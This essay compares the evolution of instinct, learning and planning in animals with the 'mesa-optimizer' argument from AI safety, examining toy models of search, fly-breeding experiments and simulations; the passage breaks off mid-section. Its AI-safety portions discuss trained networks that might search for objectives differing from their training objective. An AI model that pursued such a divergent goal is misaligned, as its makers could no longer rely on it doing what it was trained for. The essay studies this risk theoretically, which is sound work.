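# What the evolution of planning in animals shows about when selection produces optimizers

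## Instinct, learning, planning and the comparison with machine learning

Some animal behaviour is instinctive, which means it develops reliably without being learned. Much of the rest is learned, which means experience changes how the animal behaves later. Some mammals and birds also appear to plan, which means predicting the results of the available actions before moving and choosing the one with the best predicted result. Natural selection produced instinct, learning and planning, and biologists have long studied which conditions favour each.

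The same question matters in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They set up a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights, and use gradient descent to change the weights slightly, over and over, in the direction that improves the network's score on a training task. Natural selection also works on results, since heritable traits spread when their bearers leave more offspring, whatever mechanism in the body causes this. It has produced at least one species that makes plans, and the goals of those plans are not always the ones that leave the most offspring. If gradient descent can do the same, a trained network might pursue something other than what its makers trained it for.

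### Optimized and optimizing

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the terms for this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, plans, policies or similar options for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". An objective function is a rule that gives each option a score.

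The base optimizer is the outer process, such as natural selection or gradient descent, that selects among systems according to a base objective. If the system it arrives at is itself an optimizer, that system is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective it uses in its search is its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is not guaranteed to match the base objective. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole trained network or the whole brain, not to a small agent inside it.

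A bottle cap is not an optimizer under this definition. It keeps water in the bottle very well, but it doesn't consider or score any options. Its designer did that earlier, by searching through possible tools for one that would hold the water. Image classifiers are generally similar, because training reduced their error, but in use they map a picture to a label without searching. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, which good results alone cannot establish. This makes animals difficult to use as evidence, because field biologists mostly see behaviour, and a well-tuned reflex can look a lot like foresight.

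Abram Demski questions this boundary in *Selection vs Control* (2019), arguing that people use "optimizer" for two different things. A selection process can try any option, see how good it is and try another, and only the final output counts. A control process gets one path through the world and has to make each step a good one; his prototype is a heat-seeking missile. Plants, he writes, are "like very complex thermostats" because they achieve complicated things in complicated environments with no apparent target written down inside. Hubinger and colleagues count only selection as optimization. Demski thinks a powerful controller that does no search could also go badly wrong, which is a fair point about danger. But the claim that people draw from evolution is about search, so the animal evidence should be judged by the narrower definition.

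Demski also notes that a controller can contain a search. A chess program is a controller because every move it makes in a real game counts, and it chooses each move by searching through many possible ones. A planning animal would also be a controller with a search inside.

### Four kinds of control

In *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods*, Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto (2019) sort adaptations by how much natural selection fixes in advance and how much it leaves to the individual. Adding planning to their categories gives four kinds of control over behaviour.

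**Fixed response.** Their example is a body trait, the stripes that every zebra has. A behavioural example is how the greylag goose rolls a displaced egg back to the nest with its bill, often finishing the movement even if someone removes the egg halfway through. The goose inherits this behaviour from selection over many generations and does not compare alternatives itself.

**Cue-triggered plasticity.** Plasticity is the capacity of one genotype to produce different traits or behaviours in different conditions. In some species of *Daphnia*, the water flea, signs of predators trigger the growth of defensive armour. The animal detects the signs, but it inherits the response to them rather than learning it. Behavioural switches work the same way. Frankenhuis and colleagues expect such switches where there are few different conditions, because selection can then provide a response for each.

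**Learning from reward.** Sticklebacks get better at handling food by trying different techniques and keeping those that work best. The fish inherits this way of learning but has to discover the good techniques itself. The number of offspring it eventually has comes far too late to guide this learning, so its nervous system relies on a reward signal that tends to accompany success. Learning this way requires repetition and mistakes that aren't too harmful. In its simplest form, called habit-based or model-free control, the animal chooses actions by values built up from past outcomes, without considering what each action will lead to now.

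**Planning**, technically called model-based control, means choosing actions by simulating their possible consequences with an internal model and comparing the results, so an animal can evaluate actions it never carries out. Rats that know a maze but are unsure where to go stop at a fork and look back and forth along the paths. Some cells in the hippocampus normally fire when the rat is at a particular spot, but during these pauses they fire in sequences that follow the path ahead. The rats pause less as a route becomes routine, then start pausing again when the experimenter moves the reward. Many neuroscientists interpret the sequences as simulated journeys, though researchers disagree about how much of the behaviour simpler learning could explain.

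### Why learning is not yet search

A made-up rat shows the difference between a habit and a plan. Suppose it has two cups to visit, and a habit system that stores a value $V$ for each. After every visit the system corrects the stored value towards the reward $r$ that it got:

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.2\,(r - V)$$

After long experience, the rat's habit system assigns a value of 1 to the left cup and 0.5 to the right cup. The rat then sees someone empty the left cup for good. This doesn't change the values, because only visits do. The rat goes left and finds nothing, and the left cup's value drops to 0.8. Three more visits lower it to 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41, so the rat makes four wasted trips before it switches to the right cup.

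A planning rat holds a model, the chance $P(s \mid a)$ that action $a$ leads to outcome $s$, together with a worth $u(s)$ for each outcome. It computes

$$\sum_s P(s \mid a)\,u(s)$$

for each action and takes the highest. The sight of the emptied cup changes $P$, and the rat goes right on the first trip. Its list of actions is a search space, and $u$ is an objective that the brain itself represents. This is plainly what the 2019 definition describes. The goose has no list of options to compare, and the water flea's switch is a lookup. The habit rat does compare two stored numbers, but it never examines what either action would bring about.

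Both rats learn, however, which is a problem for much of the evidence, as a second made-up case shows. Suppose the food stays in one cup for a rat's whole life, but the side changes at random from one generation to the next. Environmental stability, meaning how far the best response stays the same across generations, is low. Cue reliability, meaning how accurately experience within one lifetime indicates the best response, is high. A lineage with an instinct to go left does badly in about half of all generations. Habit learners waste a few trips and then eat well, so selection favours them over the instinct.

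Planners would gain almost nothing here, because they too must find out where the food is, and their calculation then gives the same answer as the habit. They also need more brain tissue and spend more time standing at the fork, and planning may be harder for the base optimizer to find in the first place. An experimenter who set up this population and saw learning evolve would have shown that learning can beat instinct, but would have no result about search. To test whether search evolves, the experiment has to include situations, like the emptied cup, in which stored values lead to the wrong choice and a model would have led to the right one.

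A system can also plan without learning. A chess program can search using rules and scores that its programmers wrote, and learn nothing from one game to the next.

One complication is that Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer includes the learning algorithms of machine learning, because those algorithms search through possible weights for ones that do well on some objective. By the same reasoning, one might say that a stickleback's brain searches through ways of handling food. They also wrote in 2019 that the existing research closest to producing mesa-optimizers was work on networks that had learned to learn, which adapt to a new task while their weights stay fixed. This is now called in-context learning, in which a model adapts to information in its prompt (the input it is working on) without changing its parameters. In-weights learning stores knowledge in those parameters.

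Whether that amounts to search depends on what the network computes internally. Much of the early work used bandit problems, in which a player faces several slot machines with unknown odds. A good player tries each machine for a while and then stays with the best, which requires only a running tally. Demski classes the bandit problem as control, since every pull affects the player's score and the player cannot sample options without consequences. On this reading the stickleback is also a controller, because it tests its techniques one at a time on real food. A learner might still run a search internally, but showing this takes evidence beyond the fact that it learns.

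### How the 2019 paper uses evolution

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate their terms. They write that, to a first approximation, natural selection selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism gets into later generations, through relatives as well as its own offspring. Most organisms, such as plants, run heuristics that evolution selected beforehand and are not trying to achieve anything. Humans run such heuristics too, but some of their behaviour comes from goal-directed search in the brain, so they can do things that are completely new from the standpoint of evolution, such as building computers. Their goals also differ from what evolution selected for, since people rarely care how common their genes are and some decide to have no children. Evolution is thus the base optimizer, and human brains are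 mesa-optimizers with a different objective.

According to a footnote to this passage, the situation with evolution is more complicated, and the comparison is not expected to stand up to intense scrutiny. The footnote describes it as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". The existence proof is the stronger claim. Human brains do show that an outer process which scores only reproduction can produce a system that searches. But one case cannot show how often this happens, what caused it, or whether gradient descent is similar enough to evolution for the same thing to happen there.

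Later, however, the paper uses the comparison as more than an illustration. It notes that human survival on the savanna did seem to benefit from mesa-optimization, and it returns to plants and animals to argue that diverse environments favour mesa-optimization. It also points out a difference that could count against the parallel. Evolution selects a genome, which specifies the brain only indirectly, and this information funnel may favour compact general procedures such as search, whereas gradient descent sets a network's weights directly.

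The contrast between plants and humans also leaves out the most informative cases, which lie between the two and include sticklebacks, water fleas and most other animals. Hubinger and colleagues do mention these animals, but they say that "animals with nervous systems" in general perform their own optimization, which puts habit learners and planners in one class. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, a popular version on the blog Astral Codex Ten, goes straight from "mechanical insects" to humans, although insects also learn. A honeybee, for example, soon learns which colours of flower carry nectar. The post usefully cautions that no law makes optimizers work better than systems that only execute instincts.

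Even humans count as optimizers only if the definition is somewhat loose. People act from habit much of the time, and nobody has found a single objective written down in the brain. Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, wants the definition to include humans, and therefore allows an optimizer to have inconsistent goals and to choose some actions for other reasons, as long as it at least sometimes plans in pursuit of a goal. This reading seems sensible, since it includes humans and any rat that really does simulate its routes but still excludes the goose.

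Researchers disagree about what made flexible control, and planning in particular, advantageous. Hubinger and colleagues stress variety. When most situations are new, they argue, an animal that searches can work out a response to each, whereas selection can only prepare responses that must serve across all of them. In much of the biological theory, predictability is decisive instead, and flexibility is favoured when the best response changes between generations but experience within a lifetime is still a good guide to it. Another view is that planning beats habit only in certain tasks, chiefly those where an animal can perceive far enough ahead, and has enough time, to compare several possible futures. Others expect planning only in lineages that could get enough energy to run the brain it requires. Byrnes objects to comparing evolution with machine learning, arguing that engineers are at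 least about as likely to build AI that learns the way a single brain does, guided by rewards over one long life, as to find it through an evolution-like search over algorithms.

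## The view that varied environments favour internal search

A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly without looking ahead. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to prepare a reply to each, and in 2019 the best programs for chess, Go and shogi all relied on search. Programmers wrote the search by hand, and the programs learned the rules of thumb that guided it in training. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that search does well in these games because the positions are so diverse. They expect it to do well in any environment so varied that most situations are new, including the real world.

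### The toy model

They turn this into a calculation by measuring optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidate policies, which are complete rules for what to do. A reader commenting on the forum version of their argument, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), proposed counting the bits from the share of all possible systems that do at least as well as the chosen one. If the share is one in 1,024, choosing that system took 10 bits, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

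Hubinger and colleagues assume that reaching a given standard always takes some minimum number of bits. The base optimizer can supply them beforehand by tuning the system's responses, or the system can supply them itself by searching on the spot. The model has four quantities:

- $P$ is the total number of bits that the base optimizer has to spend. In machine learning it is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
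- $N$ is the number of distinct situations, each of which needs a completely different policy.
- $x$ is the number of bits of search that the finished system applies to whichever situation it is in.
- $f(x)$ is the number of bits that the base optimizer must spend to find a system capable of that much search.

This leaves $P - f(x)$ bits for tuning. The base optimizer is supposed to maximize performance in the worst situation, so it spreads these bits evenly and each situation gets $(P - f(x))/N$. The system's own $x$ bits need no dividing, because it searches afresh every time. The best amount of search is therefore

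$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right], \qquad f(x) \le P$$

where "arg max" means the value of $x$ that makes the bracket largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives $f'(x^*) = N$, which has a simple meaning. Improving every situation by one bit through tuning costs $N$ bits, one per situation. Improving every situation by one bit through search costs $f'(x)$, the price of the next bit of search. Search is the better purchase until that price reaches $N$.

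Suppose, with invented numbers, that $P = 1{,}000$ and $f(x) = 10x^2$, so that each bit of search is harder to find than the last. Then $f'(x) = 20x$ and $x^* = N/20$. The budget limits $x$ to 10 bits, since $10 \times 10^2 = 1{,}000$.

| Situations ($N$) | Best amount of search ($x^*$) | Tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total without any search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
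| 100 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Search hardly matters with 20 situations, supplies 5 of the 12.5 bits with 100, and supplies all the bits from 200 onwards. Variety still makes the environment harder, but a system that searches never falls below 10 bits, while one that relies on tuning alone declines towards zero.

The gradual rise comes from the choice of $f$. If every bit of search costs the same, say $f(x) = 50x$, the bracket becomes

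$$\frac{1{,}000}{N} + x\left(1 - \frac{50}{N}\right)$$

Below 50 situations, each bit of search lowers the total, so the best amount is zero. Above 50, each bit raises it, so the whole budget should go to search, which is enough for 20 bits. At exactly 50, the choice makes no difference. A small increase in variety that crosses 50 could therefore turn a lineage that relies only on instinct into one that relies only on planning.

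Hubinger and colleagues also mention that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. In the first example, suppose the base optimizer must put 400 bits into search before seeing any improvement, and then needs a further $10x^2$ bits to get $x$ bits of search. The best amount of search is now zero up to $N = 126$ and jumps to about 6 bits at $N = 127$. Even then, the base optimizer may never develop search, because natural selection and gradient descent both proceed by small steps, and the early steps towards search would bring no benefit. Nobody knows the shape of $f$ for brains or for neural networks, so the model cannot predict how much variety is enough.

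### Search as compression

A second argument in the 2019 paper applies even when environments vary little. Base optimizers tend to favour simpler systems, and a search procedure can encode a complicated policy compactly. For example, a route through a maze of 1,000 junctions with two exits each takes 1,000 bits to write down, one per turn. A program that finds a path through any maze can be shorter than that, and it gets no longer as the maze grows. Under enough pressure for brevity, training on a single maze could produce a system that solves all of them. Compression does not help when the task has no structure to exploit, as when a classifier has to learn random labels.

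Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate this view with two drivers in *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). One driver memorizes the turns for each trip, while the other learns the street map and plots routes on it. To travel between any two of 20 places, the first driver needs 380 lists of turns, counting each direction separately, while the second needs one map and one method.

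The driver with the map is planning, but a short procedure need not involve planning. Anyone who keeps a hand on the left-hand wall will get out of a maze whose walls all connect to the outside, and this rule is shorter than a search program and compares no routes. Pressure for short descriptions favours any short procedure that works, whether or not it uses search. Search also takes time, and Hubinger and colleagues expect pressure for quick answers to disfavour it.

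### The environmental complexity thesis

Philosophy of biology had a broader version of the idea long before 2019. Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Naturalism and teleology*, the first chapter of his 1996 book *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*, calls it the environmental complexity thesis. On this view, the function of cognition is to help an organism cope with complex surroundings. Complexity here means variety, such as food that moves around or seasons that differ. If one behaviour were best in all conditions, an organism would gain nothing by tracking them.

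The thesis covers much more than search. It does not depend on any particular theory of how the cognitive machinery works, as a review of the book in Times Higher Education pointed out. Pamela Lyon applies it to bacteria in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* (2017). Microbiologists already accept that species with more complex ecologies carry more signalling proteins, which detect conditions and pass the information on inside the cell. Lyon warns, though, that the number of proteins is not always a good guide to how complex the behaviour is. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a version that distinguishes complex behaviour from complex mechanism and relates both to coping with variable surroundings. If the thesis is true of a single cell, it gives no reason to expect planning.

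*Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, 2024) presents a mathematical model of the first step, from ignoring the surroundings to responding to them. Its example is a jellyfish with predators. One type always swims hard, which is safe but wastes energy. A mutant swims hard only when its touch receptors register a strong enough signal, so it saves energy but sometimes misses a predator.

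Complexity here is the fitness lost by fleeing needlessly divided by the fitness lost by missing a predator, with each loss weighted by how often it could occur. In one case, a predator is present a quarter of the time, missing it reduces fitness by 40 units, and a needless escape reduces fitness by 6.67. Complexity is then $(6.67 \times 0.75)/(40 \times 0.25)$, or about 0.5. As the ratio approaches 1, the mutant can spread under a wider range of conditions, as the thesis predicts.

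Once a lineage responds to signals, however, a more regular environment can favour either better senses or a fixed behaviour. If predators become deadlier, jellyfish whose senses are already good evolve better ones, while those with poor senses lose out to the type that always swims. These jellyfish neither learn nor plan, and they face only two situations, so the result supports the general thesis but doesn't test the claim that a large $N$ favours search.

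In *Complexity revisited* (2017), Godfrey-Smith still saw value in the thesis but regretted presenting it as a purely externalist explanation, meaning one that accounts for what is inside an organism by what is outside it. He was responding to Fred Keijzer and Argyris Arnellos, who had questioned whether complex surroundings can explain how animals first came to have coordinated senses and muscles.

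Hubinger and colleagues argue that plant behaviour is simple because the world is diverse and evolution has to spread its tuning across it. But by their own formula, a large $N$ should have favoured search in plants as well. An oak and a jay living in its branches go through the same winters, yet only the jay has a brain. Something other than the variety of their surroundings must explain the difference, perhaps that a plant could do little with a plan.

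### How often has selection found it?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that natural selection produces wanting "over and over" because strategies for reaching an outcome work against a wider range of obstacles than fixed scripts do. This is again the argument from variety, and they cite the history of life as evidence for it.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe behaviour as "wantlike" if it steers robustly towards some result. They include amoebas and thermostats, while acknowledging that a thermostat neither predicts consequences nor searches through actions. Their main animal case is the *Sphex* wasp, which the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre studied in the nineteenth century. The wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect it, then comes out to fetch the cricket. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. She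 did this forty times in a row. In another colony, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Yudkowsky and Soares note that nobody can tell what happened in her brain. Learning from experience would explain the change, and so might slightly more flexible reflexes.

Godfrey-Smith (2018) gives a better count in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, which revises a scheme by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett's Darwinian creatures adapt only by natural selection, his Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error, and his Popperian creatures can test an action internally before performing it. Godfrey-Smith adds classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food.

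Drawing on a 2013 review of learning in invertebrates, he finds classical conditioning in nearly every major group of animals with a left and a right side, including in a nematode worm with 302 neurons. Reports of trial-and-error learning are patchier, covering bees, crabs and crickets but not spiders or millipedes. This suggests that trial-and-error learning evolved several times, although some gaps may only mean that nobody has run the right experiment.

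Popperian creatures may have evolved only once. Godfrey-Smith calls the ability "quite demanding" and thinks it unclear whether any animals besides people have it, though some mammals and birds might. Dennett sometimes requires only that an animal use information from its surroundings to filter which new behaviours it tries, a standard that fish meet. Godfrey-Smith objects that classical conditioning would also meet it, and that a Popperian creature has to assess consequences internally. His standard is the better one here because it is close to the definition of a mesa-optimizer. By that standard, learning has evolved repeatedly but internal search only rarely, even though almost every animal lives in a varied environment.

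Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even a little planning is useful. If extra flexibility were useless until it reached the human level, they argue, the mouse would have kept a brain the size of a spider's and saved the energy. This shows that the mouse's larger brain is useful, but not that the extra tissue is used for planning, since sharper senses, finer control of movement and better habit learning need neurons too. The biologist Anna Dornhaus, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, takes a position in between. She thinks that evolution on other planets could well produce creatures that learn, use tools and predict their surroundings, but she distinguishes these abilities from intelligence like ours.

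### What the model leaves out

One reason for the mismatch is that $x$ in the toy model stands for any optimization that the finished system does for itself. A stickleback that learns by trial and error also directs its effort at the situation it is in, so its learning counts towards $x$ just as a planner's search does. Unlike trial and error, search gives a good response on the first attempt, which is most valuable when a situation will not recur or when a mistake would be fatal. If the situation changes only from one generation to the next, like the side with the food in the earlier example, habit learning is enough even when $N$ is very large.

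The model also depends on the assumption that finding a search procedure takes the same effort however many situations there are. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same everywhere. In the forum discussion of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a reader called this "blatantly false" for anything short of an idealized reasoner. Practical search relies on knowledge of its domain, which the base optimizer has to put in. For example, finding the longest path through a network is hard in general but easy if the links never form a loop, so a method built for the easy case fails on the rest. A co-author of the paper conceded that the effort varies but expected environments to differ mostly in how much search they require. The reader had the opposite intuition, and neither offered a measurement.

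The result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose the cost instead grows in proportion to the number of situations, with $f(x) = 0.1Nx^2$, which equals the earlier $10x^2$ at $N = 100$. The bracket becomes $1{,}000/N - 0.1x^2 + x$, and the best amount of search is 5 bits whether there are 20 situations or 400. Beyond 400, the budget no longer covers 5 bits, and the amount falls to about 3 at $N = 1{,}000$. Variety therefore favours search only if the cost of finding search grows more slowly than the number of situations.

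It is also unclear what counts as a distinct situation, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. If 200 situations fall into 20 groups that each share a response, the effective $N$ is 20 and the best amount of search in the first example drops from 10 bits to 1. A single rule can be enough even in a highly varied environment. Another forum reader gave the example of GPT-2, an early language model that did well on many tasks with the single policy of predicting text. Similarly, the bacterium *E. coli* swims straight for longer while conditions are improving and otherwise turns at random more often, which leads it towards food however the food is arranged.

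The formula gives every bit of search full weight, which is correct only if the system knows its options, their outcomes and how good those outcomes are. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, searched using the exact rules of each game. A forum reader noted that the developers of the leading systems for the video games Dota and StarCraft had relied mostly on training instead of this approach, though nobody could rule out that those networks searched internally.

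Another reader invented a game in which search does seem indispensable. A player adds A or B to a string of text, a scrambling function turns the result into a new string, and after ten rounds the first bit of the string decides who wins. The scrambling destroys any pattern that a rule of thumb could use, but a solo player who can compute the function can try sequences until one wins. Few animals know the workings of their world that exactly. The model also leaves out the food and time an animal would use to run the search. If each bit of search used food and time worth 0.6 bits, the best amount of search at $N = 100$ would fall from 5 bits to 2.

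Finally, the system has to tell which situation it is in. Tuned responses require this as much as search does, because an animal with 100 excellent responses still has to pick the right one. When the available cues are too poor for that, a lineage may do better with a single response that is tolerable in every situation, as with the jellyfish that never stops swimming.

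## The view that predictability, not variety, decides

Biologists who study the evolution of learning have mostly asked how predictable an animal's world is. They compare animals that inherit a response with animals that learn one, and they do not test whether any of them plans.

The theory starts from two extreme cases, both described in *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994). In a world that never changes, an inherited response suits every generation, so an animal that had to learn it would spend time and make mistakes for no benefit. In a world where past and present give no information about the future, an animal can learn nothing useful, so the means of learning are wasted. Both arguments assume that learning lowers fitness when it brings no benefit.

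In 1991, the behavioural ecologist David Stephens addressed the cases between these extremes by comparing the timing of change with the length of an animal's life. Bergman and Feldman report his conclusion that learning is useful for dealing with events that change between generations but are regular within one. Regularity within a lifetime matters because what an animal learns is useful only while it remains true. Conditions can also change within a lifetime, provided that each set of conditions lasts long enough for the animal to discover it and then benefit.

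On this view, variety alone is a poor guide to whether selection favours learning, because equally varied environments can differ in how predictable they are. For example, three valleys could each have 100 kinds of berry, half of them poisonous. In the first valley the poisonous kinds never change, so selection can give the birds an inborn aversion to each, and they don't need to learn. In the second the poisonous kinds change every generation but stay the same throughout a bird's life, which favours birds that learn from a small taste. In the third they change at random every day, so neither a bird's own experience nor its ancestors' helps.

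### Reliability and fixity

In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) split change into two quantities, environmental stability ("fixity") and cue reliability ("reliability").

A simplified version of their model has an animal choosing between two options, one of which is right. Let $f$ be the chance that the inherited response is right, $r$ the chance that experience points to the right option, and $c$ the cost of learning, measured in correct choices. A cost of 0.05 is then equivalent to losing one correct choice in twenty. Learning wins when

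$$r - c > f$$

With $c = 0.05$, four combinations give these results:

| Reliability ($r$) | Fixity ($f$) | Return from learning ($r - c$) | Return from instinct ($f$) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.6 | Learning |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.9 | Instinct |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.6 | Instinct |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.9 | Instinct |

An unstable environment therefore favours learning only if experience is reliable enough. The inequality also implies that no learner can do better than instinct if $f = 1$. If experience is no better than a coin toss ($r = 0.5$), learning does worse than instinct at any cost above zero, because an instinct for whichever option is right more often is correct at least half the time.

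*Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2016) describes the paradox that change can select both for learning and against it. Suppose the right option switches each day with probability $s$, and an animal acts today on what it learned yesterday. Its experience is then right with probability $r = 1 - s$. Over many generations each option is right half the time, so $f = 0.5$, and with $c = 0.05$ learning does better than instinct as long as $s$ is below 0.45. At $s = 0.1$ the learner's return is 0.85. At $s = 0.48$ it is 0.47, slightly below the 0.5 from instinct. Very slow change also favours instinct. If the right option switches only once in several hundred generations, selection has time to adjust instinct after each switch, so $f$ is close to 1 for most animals.

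The number of different situations, which was decisive in Hubinger and colleagues' model, does not appear in this inequality, but it can still matter through $f$. Suppose an animal might face any of 200 problems, each with two possible answers, and the right answers never change. Its brain has room for 20 responses. If it inherits all 20, it is prepared for a tenth of the problems and guesses at the rest, so $f = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$. But if each animal meets only 15 of the problems in its life, and meets each of them many times, it can learn and store every answer it needs. Learning is then better than inheriting the responses, even though nothing changes between generations. Variety has lowered $f$, as Hubinger and colleagues would expect, but the learner also needs the problems to recur, because its experience would be useless if each came up only once in a lifetime.

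The inequality extends to planning. If a planner chooses correctly with probability $r_P$ at a cost of $c_P$, and a habit learner with probability $r_H$ at a cost of $c_H$, the planner wins when

$$r_P - r_H > c_P - c_H$$

In the earlier case of food that changes sides between generations, the left side of the inequality is close to zero, so even a small extra disadvantage rules out planning.

### Selecting for learning in fruit flies

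Fruit flies can learn, and their generations are short enough for researchers to watch selection act on this ability. *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery 2003) describes an experiment that Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki published in 2002. Earlier researchers had scored rats or flies on a learning task and bred from the best. That method shows that animals can inherit a better ability to learn, but it selects for learning regardless of side effects. Mery and Kawecki instead set up conditions in which learning would help a fly leave offspring, and any drawbacks of learning would reduce the number it left.

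They kept eight experimental and eight control populations, descended from 2,000 flies caught in Basel. In each generation, 150 flies from every population spent nine hours in a dark cage with two jellies to lay eggs on, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one of the jellies in the experimental cages also contained bitter quinine. The flies avoided it from the start, laying only about 2% of their eggs there. The experimenters put in fresh jellies without quinine after three hours and again after six. They bred the next generation from eggs laid during the last three hours on the fruit that had not contained quinine, so a fly that still avoided the other fruit left more offspring.

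The quinine was in the pineapple in odd-numbered generations and in the orange in even-numbered ones, so an inborn preference for either fruit would have been right only half the time, but the quinine was always an accurate guide. In the model's terms, $f$ was 0.5 and $r$ was 1. The control flies went through the same routine but never encountered quinine.

At first, the quinine had no detectable effect on where the flies laid their eggs later in the day. From about generation 15, the experimental flies consistently laid a larger share of their eggs on the right fruit than the controls did. Mery and Kawecki calculated that the improvement by generation 23 would give these flies a 15% fitness advantage under the experiment's conditions, assuming that a fly's contribution to the next generation is proportional to the share of its eggs on the right fruit. In tests without quinine, the two groups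 had the same preferences, so selection had not changed the inborn taste for either fruit.

Further tests showed that the experimental flies had evolved faster learning and better memory. A single 45-minute exposure to a jelly with quinine changed where they laid their eggs. Control flies needed three such exposures to learn to avoid pineapple and five to learn to avoid orange, though after seven they avoided the fruit as strongly as the experimental flies did. The experimental flies still showed the effect three hours after training, while the controls had lost it within two. The improvement also extended to apple and tomato jellies, which had not been used in the selection.

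Mery and Kawecki report results up to generation 51, but most of the change came in the first 20 generations. An insecticide accident in generation 27 wiped out one experimental and one control population and interrupted the selection. Progress was slower afterwards, probably because the populations had lost genetic variation. Better learning also had a drawback, since the better learners' larvae competed less well than those of the controls.

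The experiment is good evidence that selection can improve learning quickly under the conditions the theory specifies. But the flies could already learn. The experimenters also never made the quinine an unreliable guide, so the results cannot separate the effect of reliability from that of change. Planning gave no advantage in the task, because a fly needed only to associate one fruit with a bad taste and remember this for a few hours.

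In their 2009 experiment, Dunlap and Stephens varied both the fixity of the best action and the reliability of experience across fly populations for 30 generations. *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), the dissertation behind the published study, reports that the interaction of the two variables determined where learning evolved and where non-learning did, meaning that the effect of each variable depended on the level of the other. Likewise, in the table above, raising $f$ from 0.6 to 0.9 changes the winner when $r$ is 0.8 but not when $r$ is 0.6. The experiment is the most direct test of the theory in animals, and it supports predictability over the simpler idea that change by itself favours learning.

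Animals learn some associations more easily than others, a bias psychologists call prepared learning. The review *Origins of Knowledge* recounts that rats readily learn to avoid a taste that precedes sickness, and to fear a light or sound that precedes an electric shock, but have trouble with the reverse pairings. In a second experiment, described in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) bred flies in environments where odour, colour, both or neither gave reliable information. After 40 generations, flies from environments with reliable odours learned better about odours than about colours, and flies from environments with reliable colours did the opposite.

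This result does not fit easily with the idea that selection produces general problem-solvers in difficult environments. The flies became better at learning from the kind of cue that had been informative for their ancestors. The flies that transferred their learning to apple and tomato jellies had generalized further, but they could still tell the new jellies apart by smell or taste, as they could the old ones. Researchers cannot test how far the abilities of Dunlap's flies extended, because her laboratory lost the evolved populations in the pandemic shutdown, according to its page *experimental evolution of cognition* on Cognition on the Wing.

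A finding in flies goes against the simplest form of the theory. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, studied evolution in a constant environment, where the argument from fixity predicts only inherited responses. Learning improved there too, as Mery's thesis reports. A likely reason is that $f$ depends on the population as well as the environment. Even if the same choice is right in every generation, flies that have not yet evolved a strong preference for it often choose wrongly, and learning helps them until they do. The inequality with $f$ close to 1 describes a population that has had time to adapt, so it is a poor guide to what evolves before then.

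*Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, a review of the field, reports that few experiments have directly tested the theory so far. It also finds that models define "change" in markedly different ways, so it is easy to think that two models disagree when they describe different quantities.

### Learning in simulated evolution

Simulations can run far longer than fly experiments. In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, Kozielska and Weissing (2024) gave each of 1,000 simulated animals a small neural network that predicts the quality of a food from a cue such as its colour. Each animal lives for 500 steps. It first samples foods and learns their true quality, then forages, choosing at each step whichever of five foods its network rates highest. Animals that gather more energy tend to have more offspring. The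 offspring inherit the network their parent was born with, apart from occasional mutations, and none of what the parent learned.

Learning changes only the four weights that lead into the network's output:

$$\Delta w = L\,(Q - Q_p)\,x$$

Here $Q$ is the true quality, $Q_p$ is the predicted quality, $x$ is the activity of the node that the weight comes from, and $L$ is the learning rate, which is heritable. The rule is much like the habit rat's, and these animals are also habit learners because they compare predicted values without simulating any sequence of actions.

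Kozielska and Weissing varied how often and how far the best cue moved. When it moved far every generation, networks that could not learn did no better than random choice, obtaining about 41% of the energy in the best food on offer. When it moved a short way once every 100 generations, the non-learning networks chose almost as well as learners and gathered more energy overall, because they spent no time sampling.

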